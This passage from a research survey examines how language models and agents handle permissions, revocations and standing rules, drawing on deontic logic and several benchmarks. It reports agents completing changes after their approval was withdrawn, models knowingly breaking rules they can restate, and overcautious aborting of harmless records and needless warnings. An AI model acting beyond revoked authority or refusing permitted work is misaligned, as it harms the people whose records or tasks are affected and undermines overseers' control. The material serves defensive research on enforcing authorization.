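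*ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) adds and removes both facts and rules over several turns, and reports that models often fail to stay logically consistent. According to Park and colleagues, ReviseQA removes premises only when this changes the answer. It therefore can't test whether a model keeps a conclusion that the remaining premises still support.

### Noticing that a condition has come true

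In all of these experiments, someone announces the change and then asks the question again. A clinic's assistant would often have to connect a request with something a patient said much earlier, without being reminded. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability, which psychologists call *prospective memory*. A user mentions something in passing, the conversation moves on, and a later message makes that remark relevant. For example, a user says they must not place any takeout order over $50, and later asks for help ordering an $85 sushi platter. The model should point out the conflict without being asked.

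The benchmark has 1,265 tasks in three versions:

- In the *clean* version, the later message stands alone.
- In the *overloaded* version, it also contains an unrelated request, such as a question about how to boil pasta.
- In the *negative* version, there is nothing to warn about. The user orders a $25 sandwich instead, or has already dealt with the problem.

The conversations average about 2,500 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also padded them to about 40,000 tokens with unrelated dialogue. GPT-4o judged whether each response gave the expected reminder.

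| Model | Length | Clean | Overloaded | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | short | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40,000 | 92.6% | 78.3% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | short | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 40,000 | 61.7% | 34.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | short | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40,000 | 51.2% | 23.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | short | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |

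GPT-5.2 almost never missed a warning in the short clean version, but it gave one in more than half of the negative cases, which needed none. This was partly because the prompt for all but the coding tasks included the instruction that a reminder "is better than letting the user forget". In a follow-up on 260 tasks, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that false alarms carried a heavy penalty. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.0% on negative cases but fell from 92% to 57% on overloaded cases. The opposite instruction made GPT-4o warn more often in every version, including the negative one. Prompting seems to affect how readily these models give warnings more than how well they identify when one is needed.

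GPT-4o missed warnings even though it could recall the earlier remark. When Zhang and colleagues asked it directly about the remark, it answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90%, when the conversation contained only the remark and the later message, to under 40% at 100,000 tokens.

"Logical Adherence", one of the benchmark's five categories, covers rules that users set for themselves, like the spending limit, and holds up best in long conversations. GPT-4.1 caught 96.2% of the clean cases in short conversations and 90.2% at 40,000 tokens. In the category covering changes of situation, such as an object left in a taxi, it caught 57.4% and 31.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to wording. A request that breaks a rule usually repeats words from the rule, whereas 94% of the remarks in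 the other category shared no content words with the message that made them matter.

In the clinic example, a request for a record would probably lead the model to recall r3, since both mention sharing records. But the patient might have objected by saying "I'd rather my old doctor didn't hear about this", which doesn't mention records. The model could then recall the rule but miss the objection that triggers it.

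### From conclusions to permissions

Most of these tasks contain no norms. The questions in bAbI, FOLIO and ProofWriter, and therefore in all of DeltaLogic, are about what is true or what follows. SimplePriority comes closer, because the model must decide who *should* be chosen under a rule with an exception and a fallback. TriggerBench's self-imposed rules are norms, but they are mostly obligations and prohibitions, and the model only has to mention them. No task requires the model to judge whether a permission still holds after its condition changes, or lets it act on the answer with a tool call.

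The reasoning in SimplePriority nevertheless has the same structure as the case where the emergency ends but the clinician is still verified. A model that fails to use the scores once the priority is removed could just as easily fail to apply r2 once r4 stops applying. This is a good reason to expect the error with permissions, at least in models like those tested. It is weaker evidence of how often the error would occur, since a few short rules about medical records may be easier or harder to follow than a ranking by score. The tests also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

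Two differences make the comparison less direct. Park and colleagues withdraw a *statement*, which resembles a correction, while most events in the clinic are changes in the world. "The emergency is over" may be easier to understand than "Withdraw the statement that B has priority". Also, a factual conclusion that loses its support becomes unknown, while a permission to share that loses its support gives way to r1, which forbids sharing. A model that becomes hesitant after every change would therefore often be right to refuse, even if it had not applied r1.

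An assistant that drops a verdict too readily could refuse a clinician who is entitled to a record or, worse, lift a prohibition that still applies. Suppose an unverified person asks for the record of a patient who has objected, and the patient then withdraws the objection. Rule r1 still forbids sharing because nobody has verified the requester. An assistant that treated the withdrawal as permission would send the record to an unverified person.

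## Granting, limiting and revoking permissions

In the clinic example, only the facts change over the six turns, but a clinic can also change its rules. Suppose that just after turn 2 it deletes r2, which lets the assistant share records with verified clinicians. The clinician's next request fails because r1 bans sharing and no exception applies. The request would also fail if the clinic had kept r2 but the clinician had lost their verified status.

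In input/output logic, losing the status changes the fact base A, whereas deleting r2 changes P, the set of explicit permissions. The difference becomes apparent in later requests.

| What happens next | If the clinician lost verified status | If the clinic deleted r2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same clinician asks again | forbidden | forbidden |
| A different verified clinician asks | permitted | forbidden |
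| The clinic repeats the first clinician's verification | permitted | forbidden |
| An emergency begins | permitted | permitted |

Someone who tells the assistant "that clinician can't have the record any more" might mean either. A test that asks only about the same clinician can't show which meaning the model applied.

Once r2 is deleted, the clinic could also delete r3 without changing any verdict, because r1 already forbids everything that r3 forbids and r4 outranks both. Hansen and van der Torre (2008), in *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms*, call such a norm *weakly redundant*. A norm is *strongly redundant* only if removing it would make no difference whatever norms were added later. r3 is not strongly redundant, because if the clinic deleted it and later restored r2, a patient's objection would no longer protect their record.

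### The power to permit

If a receptionist types "Go ahead, Dr Shah can have it," whether this creates a permission depends on the receptionist's position, which can't be determined from the words alone. The power to permit an act is also different from permission to do it. For example, a records manager might be able to approve releases without being allowed to send the records themselves.

Boella (2005), in *Permission vs authorization*, asks how an authorization from one party can affect a resource that belongs to another. He argues that the owner must delegate the power to authorize and must also give a permission conditional on the authorization. For the clinic, this permission would be a fifth rule, P(s | g), where g means "the records manager has approved this release".

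Under such a rule, the manager's approval is a fact, like the clinician's verification, and withdrawing it removes g from the fact base. So what everyone in the clinic would call revoking a permission can be a change of fact in the logic. The clinic would also have to rank the new rule, and in particular decide whether the manager's approval overrides a patient's objection.

In larger organisations, several people can permit and forbid. Hansen and van der Torre recount a game that Eugenio Bulygin devised in 1986. A king, Rex, appoints a Minister whose commands bind everyone as Rex's do, except that the Minister can't alter what Rex has commanded or permitted. Rex permits hunting on Saturday. The Minister then bans hunting for the whole week, but the ban doesn't apply to Saturday. Rex's permission limited what the Minister could forbid later, though it lifted no prohibition, since nobody had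 forbidden hunting when he gave it. Dynamic permission similarly limits what can be forbidden, but in Bulygin's game the limit comes from Rex's rank.

Hansen and van der Torre set out a formal version in which every norm has an author and every author has an area of *competence*, the set of conclusions that author may permit or forbid. A norm outside its author's competence breaks the system's rules. Norms rank in the same order as their authors, a principle lawyers call *lex superior*. Another principle, *lex posterior*, gives a later norm priority over an earlier one.

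An outranked ban is still valid. If Rex withdraws the Saturday permission, the Minister's ban takes effect on Saturdays too, because the Minister had the competence to issue it. A ban from the palace cook, who lacks that competence, would remain invalid.

The formal definition restricts the conclusion of a norm but not its condition, so it can't directly express that a receptionist may permit sharing *only during an emergency*, a limit that would matter in a clinic.

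### What deployers can let users authorise

AI companies publish similar hierarchies for their models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls its version the Chain of Command. Each policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the one with the higher level applies. In the December 2025 Model Spec, the levels run from root down through system and developer to user. Ranking by authority in this way is *lex superior*, and the Model Spec's rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority is *lex posterior*.

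The clinic's rules are set at the developer level and take precedence over anything a user types. The clinic can therefore narrow what users may authorise, for instance by telling the assistant never to release a record on a user's word alone. It can also widen what they may authorise by telling the assistant to accept a user's report of an emergency. It can't authorise anything that the root or system rules forbid.

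Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, operators (the businesses that deploy the model) can restrict what users may change about the model's behaviour. Operators can also extend users' permissions, up to the operator's own level.

Both schemes assign authority by role in the conversation. If the records manager and a stranger both type into the user's box, they start with the same authority, so the clinic needs software that confirms who is typing and passes the result to the model.

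### Repeal for the future and annulment from the start

If the clinic deletes r2 on Wednesday, whether r2 still applies to a record that the assistant shared on Monday depends on how the clinic ended the rule. In law, *abrogation* normally removes a rule from then on and leaves its past effects alone. *Annulment* removes it from the beginning, as though it had never been valid. The clinic might annul r2 if it discovered that the person who adopted it had no authority to do so.

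Facts allow the same two kinds of change.

| | Takes effect from now on | Takes effect from the start |
|---|---|---|
| A fact changes | The regulator suspends the clinician | The clinician was an impostor |
| A rule changes | The clinic repeals r2 | The clinic annuls r2 |
| Monday's release was | permitted | never permitted |

To represent this, Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, give each rule two times. The expression

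(r : A ⇒ B)ᵗ @ t′

means that, from the viewpoint of the version of the code at t′, rule r is in force at time t. Suppose someone asks whether Monday's release was permitted. From the viewpoint of Monday's code, r2 was in force on Monday, so it was. If the clinic repealed r2 on Wednesday, Wednesday's code gives the same answer. If the clinic annulled it, Wednesday's code treats r2 as not in force even on Monday, and the release becomes wrongful. Monday's version doesn't change, so an auditor can still establish that the assistant followed the rules it had.

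The changes come from *meta-rules*, whose conclusions are other rules. For example, a meta-rule might specify that if the board votes to annul a rule, the rule is void from the date of its adoption.

Annulment also has to deal with whatever people derived from the rule. Governatori and Rotolo's worked example has four rules, which translate to the clinic like this:

- Someone whom the manager names as a treating clinician may receive the record.
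- Someone who may receive the record and has a secure login may download the scans.
- Someone who may download the scans may see the appointment list.
- Members of staff may see the appointment list.

Dr Shah is on the staff, has a login and appears on the manager's list. If the clinic annuls the top rule, Dr Shah loses access to the record and the scans but keeps access to the appointment list, because the staff rule supports it independently. Governatori and Rotolo get this result by marking every conclusion that depended on the annulled rule and then checking whether an unaffected rule still supports it. Under abrogation, conclusions already derived from a rule can still hold, even though the rule no longer produces new ones.

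Keeping the appointment list while dropping the scans takes the same skill that Park and colleagues found lacking in many small models.

Legal change may not need two timelines. *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic* (Rotolo, 2010) shows that belief revision methods, with restrictions, can capture significant aspects of both annulment and abrogation. The paper adjusts Governatori and Rotolo's earlier view that such methods couldn't handle retroactive changes.

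### When one permission is granted, what else becomes allowed?

The philosopher David Lewis (1975) raised this question in *A problem about permission* with a simple game. A Master gives commands and permissions to a Slave, who tries to obey. Let W be the set of possible courses of events, or *worlds*, that are permissible at a given moment, and let [p] be the set of worlds in which p is true.

When the Master commands p, the set of permissible worlds W becomes W ∩ [p], which keeps only the worlds where p is true. Permissions are harder to model, because a permission should add only some of the worlds in [p], and the problem is to say which. Adding all of them, to give W ∪ [p], would allow far too much. Suppose the Slave has orders to carry rocks every day and never to drink the Master's wine, and on Thursday the Master says that the Slave may do no work tomorrow. In some of the worlds in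 [p], the Slave also takes Saturday off or spends Friday drinking the wine, and the Master presumably meant to allow neither.

The same difficulty arises in the clinic. Suppose the records manager tells the assistant that it may share one patient's record with Dr Shah. Emailing the record to both Dr Shah and a newspaper is one way of sharing it with Dr Shah, but the manager did not mean to permit that.

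Lewis considers five answers and finds none of them sufficient:

- *Add as little as possible.* This would leave the Slave exactly one way to spend Friday, down to the last detail.
- *Add the worlds most like those already permissible.* The holiday most like a day of carrying rocks is probably a day of lifting weights.
- *Add the worlds that were closest to being permissible.* Lewis thinks this may be right, but it requires a ranking of forbidden worlds and an account of how each new command changes that ranking.
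- *Add the worlds that serve the purposes of the arrangement.* A Slave who knew those purposes well enough wouldn't need commands, and one who didn't couldn't work out what was permitted.
- *List the requirements and strike out whichever conflicts with the permission.* The result depends on how someone wrote the list.

The appeal to purposes is probably closest to what people expect of an assistant. Lewis concedes that it could work if the Slave knew just enough about the purposes but not too much, though he finds it hard to believe that the game depends on such a delicate balance. A language model may be in roughly that position. Its training covers enough medicine for it to infer that a newspaper shouldn't get the record, but it has no way to tell whether Dr Shah is treating this patient unless somebody says so.

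Lewis shows the problem with lists by writing the same duties in two ways. If one line requires work all day on Friday and another requires it all day on Saturday, allowing a Friday holiday means striking out only the Friday line, which is the right result. But if one line requires work every morning and another every afternoon, both conflict with the holiday, and striking out both frees Saturday as well. This is less damaging for a written code than Lewis suggests, because the clinic has adopted one particular list. Still, which duties survive depends on how the author divided the rules into sentences, as with broken norms in input/output logic.

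Even the correct list of rules doesn't always determine what a new permission allows. Lewis borrows a puzzle from Thomas Cornides, adapted here to a clinic. The assistant may share a record only if it logs the request, and it may log a request only if the requester has shown identification. The manager then says, "You may share this one with someone who hasn't shown identification." Should the assistant log the request without identification, or share the record without logging the request? The permission requires an exception to one of the two rules but doesn't specify which. Lewis thinks such cases may be unclear even to someone who knows everything relevant. If so, no definite principle could be clearly right about them. The assistant would do better to ask the manager which exception to make, if it can.

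Later writers mostly try to say which requirements should give way first. *Reasoning and Change in a Language Game for Imperative and Permission Sentences* (1984), a Duke University dissertation, bases its solution on how easily one command defeats another. *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010) gives explicit permissions priority over obligations and drops obligations that are inconsistent with them. Its method comes from the AGM theory of belief revision, which grew partly out of work on repealing norms.

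Ozeki and colleagues tested whether language models can work out what follows from a permission. They didn't test whether models can work out how a new permission changes the rules around it, so their results don't show how models would handle Lewis's problem.

### One justification for the whole act

An assistant reads an approval, prepares a request and sends it a little later, and somebody may withdraw the approval in between. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, argues that what matters is whether the act has authority at the moment it takes effect. He calls this requirement *commit-time authorization*. An act needs at least one justification that has all of the following parts:

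- a live *grant*, meaning an approval that nobody has withdrawn;
- current *premises*, the facts on which the approval depends, such as the version of a document;
- completed *dependencies*, such as a second review;
- a *binding* that matches the approval to this exact act, with the same target and content;
- an *eligible path*, meaning that nobody has cancelled the piece of work that led to the request.

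A policy can leave out conditions that don't apply, but it always requires a grant and a binding. There must be at least one justification whose parts are all valid. It is easy to write a weaker check by accident, one that only requires each part to be valid in some justification, even if no single justification has all its parts valid.

In Santos-Grueiro's main example, someone gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8. Someone gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes it, while approval 3 remains active.

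| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the grant live? | yes | no |
| Does it apply to the ticket's current version? | no | yes |

The weaker check finds a live grant in approval 3 and, in approval 4, a premise that matches version 8. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and current, but nobody has given a live approval for changing version 8. The remedy is to label each piece of evidence with its justification and reject combinations of evidence from different justifications.

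In the clinic, a manager might approve the release of a two-page record, approve it again after a psychiatric report is added, and then withdraw the second approval. An assistant that treated both approvals as covering the same record would still release the psychiatric report.

In defeasible logic, rules r2 and r4 can together establish a permission, but only because each rule's condition is fully met. In the ticket example, neither approval is valid by itself.

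Security advisories for deployed agent products describe related failures. In some, the product did something the approval didn't cover. In others, an approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed. Pooling itself appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed.

### What models did when their permission ended

He then tested whether agents notice such changes. The agents worked on 18 tasks that made lasting changes to records in local services. Their system prompt permitted them to change a record only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Partway through a task, the owner of the resource withdrew the approval or changed one of the facts it depended on.

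Each model had 36 such runs in each of three conditions. In the *silent* condition it got no signal, in the *notice* condition a factual message about the change, and in the *status* condition a tool for checking whether its authority was still valid. The table gives the number of runs in which the model completed the task with an unauthorized change, when nothing outside the model blocked it. A program labelled the outcomes from the services' records, without using anything the model wrote.

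| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

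Most of the silent column doesn't measure reasoning, because the agents' ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. The other 22 involved a withdrawn approval or a cancelled path that no available tool would have shown, so any agent that finished the task would have acted without authority. These undetectable changes preceded 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 25 unauthorized completions and 21 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 30. A formal system working from the same out-of-date facts would have reached the same wrong verdict.

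GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead after 8 of the 14 changes it could have discovered, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 after 9. These failures are more informative than the others because both models had the rule in their prompt and could check for changes, but either didn't check or didn't act on what they found.

The two models differ in the status column. When notified of a revocation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never made an unauthorized completion, so it could apply the rule to a change it knew about. But it used the status tool in only a third of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol used it in nearly all. An assistant that handles revocation well when told about it may still need an instruction to check before acting, or software that checks on its behalf.

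Both models completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed, so they did not succeed by refusing everything. Qwen2.5-7B's 15 failures in the notice column were partly due to timing. In 12 of them, it prepared and made the change in one step, before the notice could arrive.

A more restrictive experiment did produce excessive caution. The models saw a record with the result of a validity check and had to commit or abort it without checking again. GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4 of the 215 records with a warning flag, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 committed none of the flagged records and 22 of the 54 harmless ones. One of the two answers was called "safe_commit", which may have influenced the models' choices.

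Ordinary benchmarks can miss unauthorized acts. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a test of agents, and withdrew the customer's authorization just before the agent's first change to the database. Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol and both Claude models made the change anyway in all three tasks. The official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

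### Enforcing a revocation

Even an agent that always checks for approval can act without it, because somebody may revoke the approval between the check and the action. Santos-Grueiro therefore puts the last check inside the service that makes the change. A separate program, CommitGate, first selects a complete justification from those the agent presents. The service then confirms the justification and makes the change in one indivisible step, so nobody can revoke the approval in between.

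In 300 runs with separate approval and ticket services, a check before sending the request stopped changes whose approval had already ended, but let through changes whose approval ended just after the check. The protected version stopped both kinds of change, and still made the change when another valid approval covered it.

LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, runs a pending tool call after a human approves it, without rechecking the approval. In 23 runs where the relevant facts changed between approval and execution, LangChain's normal path made 28 unauthorized changes, while the protected version refused all 28.

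In one LangChain case, an approval stopped applying without any interference from the experimenter. A person approved two changes to a ticket at version 7, and all five models sent both together. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied, but the normal path made the second change anyway. An agent's own permitted act can therefore end its next permission. This never happens under the clinic's rules, because releasing a record changes none of the facts they mention.

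A refusal doesn't have to end the task. In some programming tasks, the release instructions named a separately approved test site to use if approval for the live site ended. When GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models ran into a silent revocation under the protected version, they never published to the live site, and they switched to the test site in 11 of 12 cases. Without a check on the approval, the same three models published to the live site all 12 times.

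CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. Revocation is harder to enforce when approvals and records belong to different services, because neither can freeze the other's data. In that case, the approval service issues a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact act, and the record service uses it up when it makes the change. A revocation that arrives after the reservation is issued has no effect until the reservation expires. If a clinic shortened the expiry time, revocations would take effect sooner, but more legitimate releases would fail because of delays.

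Santos-Grueiro proved several of these properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. He showed that if every protected change goes through the service's check, and the check and the change happen as a single step, then every change had a complete, valid justification when it took effect. He also proved that checking each part separately isn't enough, even when all the evidence is genuine.

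The proofs cover a mathematical model of the system, not the Python programs that implement it, and they assume that the policy lists every fact that matters. If the clinic forgot to list the patient's objection as a premise, the service would release the record despite the objection, and the theorem would still be true. Other programs that check an agent's actions also depend on a complete policy.

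### Permissions that outlast the conversation

Some agents keep notes, credentials and unfinished tasks from one session to the next, so a permission can persist long after anyone remembers giving it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on such systems. Only 72 dealt with authority, meaning what currently entitles a stored item to influence an action, and only 27 offered a way to roll back the agent's state after a mistake. These are rough counts from one team's search, but the team looked specifically for work on governance and still found little.

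Rolling an agent back to a saved state can restore an approval it has already used, so the agent may repeat a payment or a release. The repeated request may be worded slightly differently, so a simple check for duplicates can miss it.

Delegation makes revocation even harder. Suppose the records manager lets a nurse approve releases, the nurse approves one for Dr Shah, and the clinic then dismisses the manager. In Governatori and Rotolo's logic, Dr Shah's permission may or may not end, depending on whether the clinic abrogates or annuls the manager's powers. According to Ding and colleagues, such cascading revocations remain largely unaddressed in deployed agents.

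One partial remedy is to make a delegated agent's authority expire automatically soon after the delegating agent stops sending signals. Another is to limit a permission by number of uses instead of by time, so that a fast agent can't do more damage than a slow one before a revocation arrives.

### Must an agent have a built-in way of processing norms?

Most of the formal work in this section comes from research on normative multi-agent systems, whose designers choose how the agents handle norms. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that this makes the field's usual definition of a norm unsuitable for language models. On that definition, a norm has emerged once a set proportion of a population has adopted a behaviour through a mechanism the researcher specified in advance, such as learning or punishment, but nobody knows what the mechanism is in a language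 model.

The objection also applies to permissions. When a revocation changes a normative system's verdict, it does so by removing a norm from a list. A language model may contain no such list, in which case it seems confused to ask whether the model keeps the list up to date.

A researcher can compare a language model's verdicts with a formal system's without assuming anything about how the model produces its verdicts. For social norms, Anagnou and Salge likewise recommend looking for the behaviour before investigating the mechanism.

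Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, compared verdicts in this way, but using people's answers as the standard. They asked five models about norms such as queueing and not littering in 30 short written stories. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL did best, with over 96% correct. The norms were all obligations and prohibitions, so the result doesn't extend to permissions.

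The objection is stronger against the claim that a model has the same internal structure as a normative system. It also points to a practical difference. Once a clinic deletes r2 from a formal system, r2 can't contribute to any later derivation. If the clinic instead tells a model mid-conversation that r2 no longer applies, the text of r2 stays in the model's input, and the model has to account for the revocation in every later reply.

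## Keeping a rule in force through a long dialogue

A formal system keeps a rule until someone deletes it. If r3 is in the clinic's rule set when the patient objects, it is still there a thousand messages later, and the verdict follows by the same steps. A language model works from the text in its input, so a rule can stop affecting its replies even though nobody has repealed it. This can happen in three ways:

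- The rule is still in the input, but the model can't find it.
- The model can state the rule but gives a reply that breaks it.
- The software running the model has replaced part of the dialogue with a summary that leaves the rule out.

A reminder should help if the model can't find the rule or a summary has left it out, but it will probably help less if the model can state the rule and still breaks it.

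### Stating a rule and following it

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) introduces StateTrack-Bench, a test that distinguishes forgetting a rule from disobeying it. Each dialogue begins with a lasting rule, such as "Never recommend any product priced above $50". Several related requests follow that don't repeat the rule, and then one that gives the model a chance to break it. At that point the test splits the dialogue into two copies. In one, the model answers the request. In the other, it lists the instructions it is under. Because the copies are separate, asking about the rule in one can't remind the model of it in the other.

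Each of seven models took 125 tests, at five points between turn 3 and turn 12. A reply counted as a success only if it followed the rule and did what the user had just asked.

| Model | Success overall | Turn 3 | Turn 12 | Failures | Failures where the model could restate the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
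| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% | 47 | 43 |

Average success barely fell, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could restate the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the pattern holds without it, since the other models could restate the rule in 27 of their 32 failures.

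The figure of 70 probably overstates how often models knowingly broke a rule, because a reply that kept the rule but answered the request badly also counted as a failure. Zhu and Yuan scored rule-keeping and answer quality separately in a small audit of 70 replies. Of these, 30 failed the combined measure but only 13 broke the rule, and the model could restate the rule in just 3 of those 13 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the rule in one of its ten tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In one example, Claude followed a rule that it refused to state, so the recall question partly measures whether a model will reveal its instructions.

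A follow-up gives cleaner evidence. It left out Gemini and used a program to check only whether each reply kept the rule. At turn 50, the other six models broke the rule in 7 of 72 replies, though they could restate it every time. Five of the seven failures involved counting something in the reply itself. One rule, for example, required every reply to end with its exact word count, and a model can remember that rule and still miscount. None of the clinic's rules requires counting, so the other two failures are more relevant.

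The benchmark also has a category for conditional rules, although its published example, the $50 limit, is a plain prohibition. Zhu and Yuan give two sets of category averages. In their discussion, models succeeded on 88.6% of conditional rules and 93.7% of remembered facts, while in their table the figures are 83.5% and 95.4%. The discussion's figures are more likely to be right, because they add up to exactly 79 failures and the table's don't. Conditional rules come last in both sets, but by the discussion's figures they trail remembered facts by about five percentage points, or nine failures.

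A strong model seems to rarely fail to find a rule that is still in its input. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) filled 97.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's input limit with 7,000 invented drug measurements, and the model answered every question about individual values correctly.

### Rules that accumulate

StateTrack-Bench mostly uses one rule per dialogue. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested up to three at once in 50-turn conversations. The rules came from real users' requests, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and a language model judged every reply. A reply succeeded only if it satisfied all the rules then in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell from the first turn to the last, on average across the 11 models and for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best.

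| How the rules arrive | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added and replaced at random | 27% | up to 12% |

Part of the 63% comes from the number of rules alone. A model that keeps each rule 80% of the time, independently of the others, will keep all three only about half the time. A fairer comparison is between the two groups that ended with three rules. After the third rule arrived, the models that received their rules one by one did worse than those that received all three at the start. Adding a rule partway through therefore seems to worsen performance beyond the effect of having more rules. A clinic should expect a model to follow a new restriction less reliably when it is added mid-session than when it is in the original prompt.

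When a new rule *replaced* an old one, accuracy returned to about its starting level and then fell faster than before. This shows that models readily adopt new rules. Handling a revoked permission depends on dropping the old rule, which this result doesn't show, because a reply that obeyed both rules would also count as correct.

SEQUOR is also limited as evidence about long dialogues. When a conversation exceeded a model's input limit, SEQUOR used a sliding window over it, so the input may in some cases no longer have included the original rule.

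### Prohibitions and requirements

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that models can stop following prohibitions over a long dialogue while still following requirements. Twelve models were each tested in conversations with a user about a software fault. At turn 2, they received a policy with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

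Gamage has results for individual rules from only four of the models. These are the rates of compliance with the two rules above:

| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | Turn 25 | Incident number, turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 63% | 37% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

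Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule had already fallen to 33% by turn 16. But the evidence for the general claim about prohibitions comes largely from this one rule. Mistral also became less reliable at avoiding code blocks, while all four models obeyed the bans on headings, first-person pronouns and the word "however" at least 87% of the time. Models didn't always follow requirements either, as Qwen ended its reports with a required tag in fewer than half the runs at every depth.

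Gamage's explanation is that the policy gets less of the model's attention as the conversation grows. He also considers another explanation, which his experiment can't rule out. A model that includes the incident number in every reply can copy its earlier replies. A model told to avoid bullet points has no similar examples to copy, and if it lapses once, it then has an example of breaking the rule.

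Either way, the asymmetry would matter for a permission that depends on a general prohibition. If r1 stopped affecting the assistant but r2 still did, nothing would forbid sharing with a stranger at turn 1. The patient might then be best protected if the assistant mistakenly inferred "others may not" from "clinicians may". If r3 stopped affecting the assistant instead, it would release the record at turns 3 and 5 despite the objection.

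Losing a permission does less damage to privacy than losing a prohibition. An assistant that had lost r2 would wrongly refuse a verified clinician, who could complain. A lost prohibition is also harder to notice, because it makes no difference when sharing is permitted anyway. An assistant that had lost both r1 and r3 would still be right at turns 2, 4 and 6.

This is an extrapolation from formatting rules, since Gamage did not test permissions or rules about disclosing information. If the rival explanation is correct, though, the clinic could take an easy precaution by requiring the assistant to write down, before each decision about a record, whether the requester is verified and whether the patient has objected. Earlier replies would then contain examples of the check.

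### Length or pressure?

The contrast between the flat averages in StateTrack-Bench and the steep declines in SEQUOR may partly reflect differences in the models and conversation lengths tested. Most of SEQUOR's models were open-weight systems from 2025 or earlier, some with only 4 billion parameters, and its conversations were four times as long as StateTrack-Bench's. SEQUOR's best model lost at most 12% when it had a single rule to follow.

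Zhu and Yuan's longer tests gave conflicting results. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 96.0% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50. In the follow-up, which checked only whether the model followed the rule, it scored 91.7% at both turns. The pilot seems to have used the combined measure, so part of the decline may reflect worse answers rather than broken rules.

The content of a conversation also affects how well models follow rules. In part of his study, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools, which made two of the models break more rules. Slightly longer neutral descriptions had much less effect on one of these models and none on the other.

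Pressure from the user can weaken a model's adherence to rules more than extra turns do. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with fixed limits and had them develop a proposal over six turns. Some simulated users only said "Continue", while others asked for more novelty or another component. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence to the limits averaged 3.77 for a single reply, 3.66 after neutral turns and 3.45 after pressure. The models could still restate their instructions with 97.3% accuracy.

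It is less clear how often the models broke limits they could restate. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the rate under pressure ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. In most of the cases Opus counted, the model had stretched a limit rather than plainly broken it. Human raters found at least one outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of single replies, so pressure does have an effect, though its size is uncertain.

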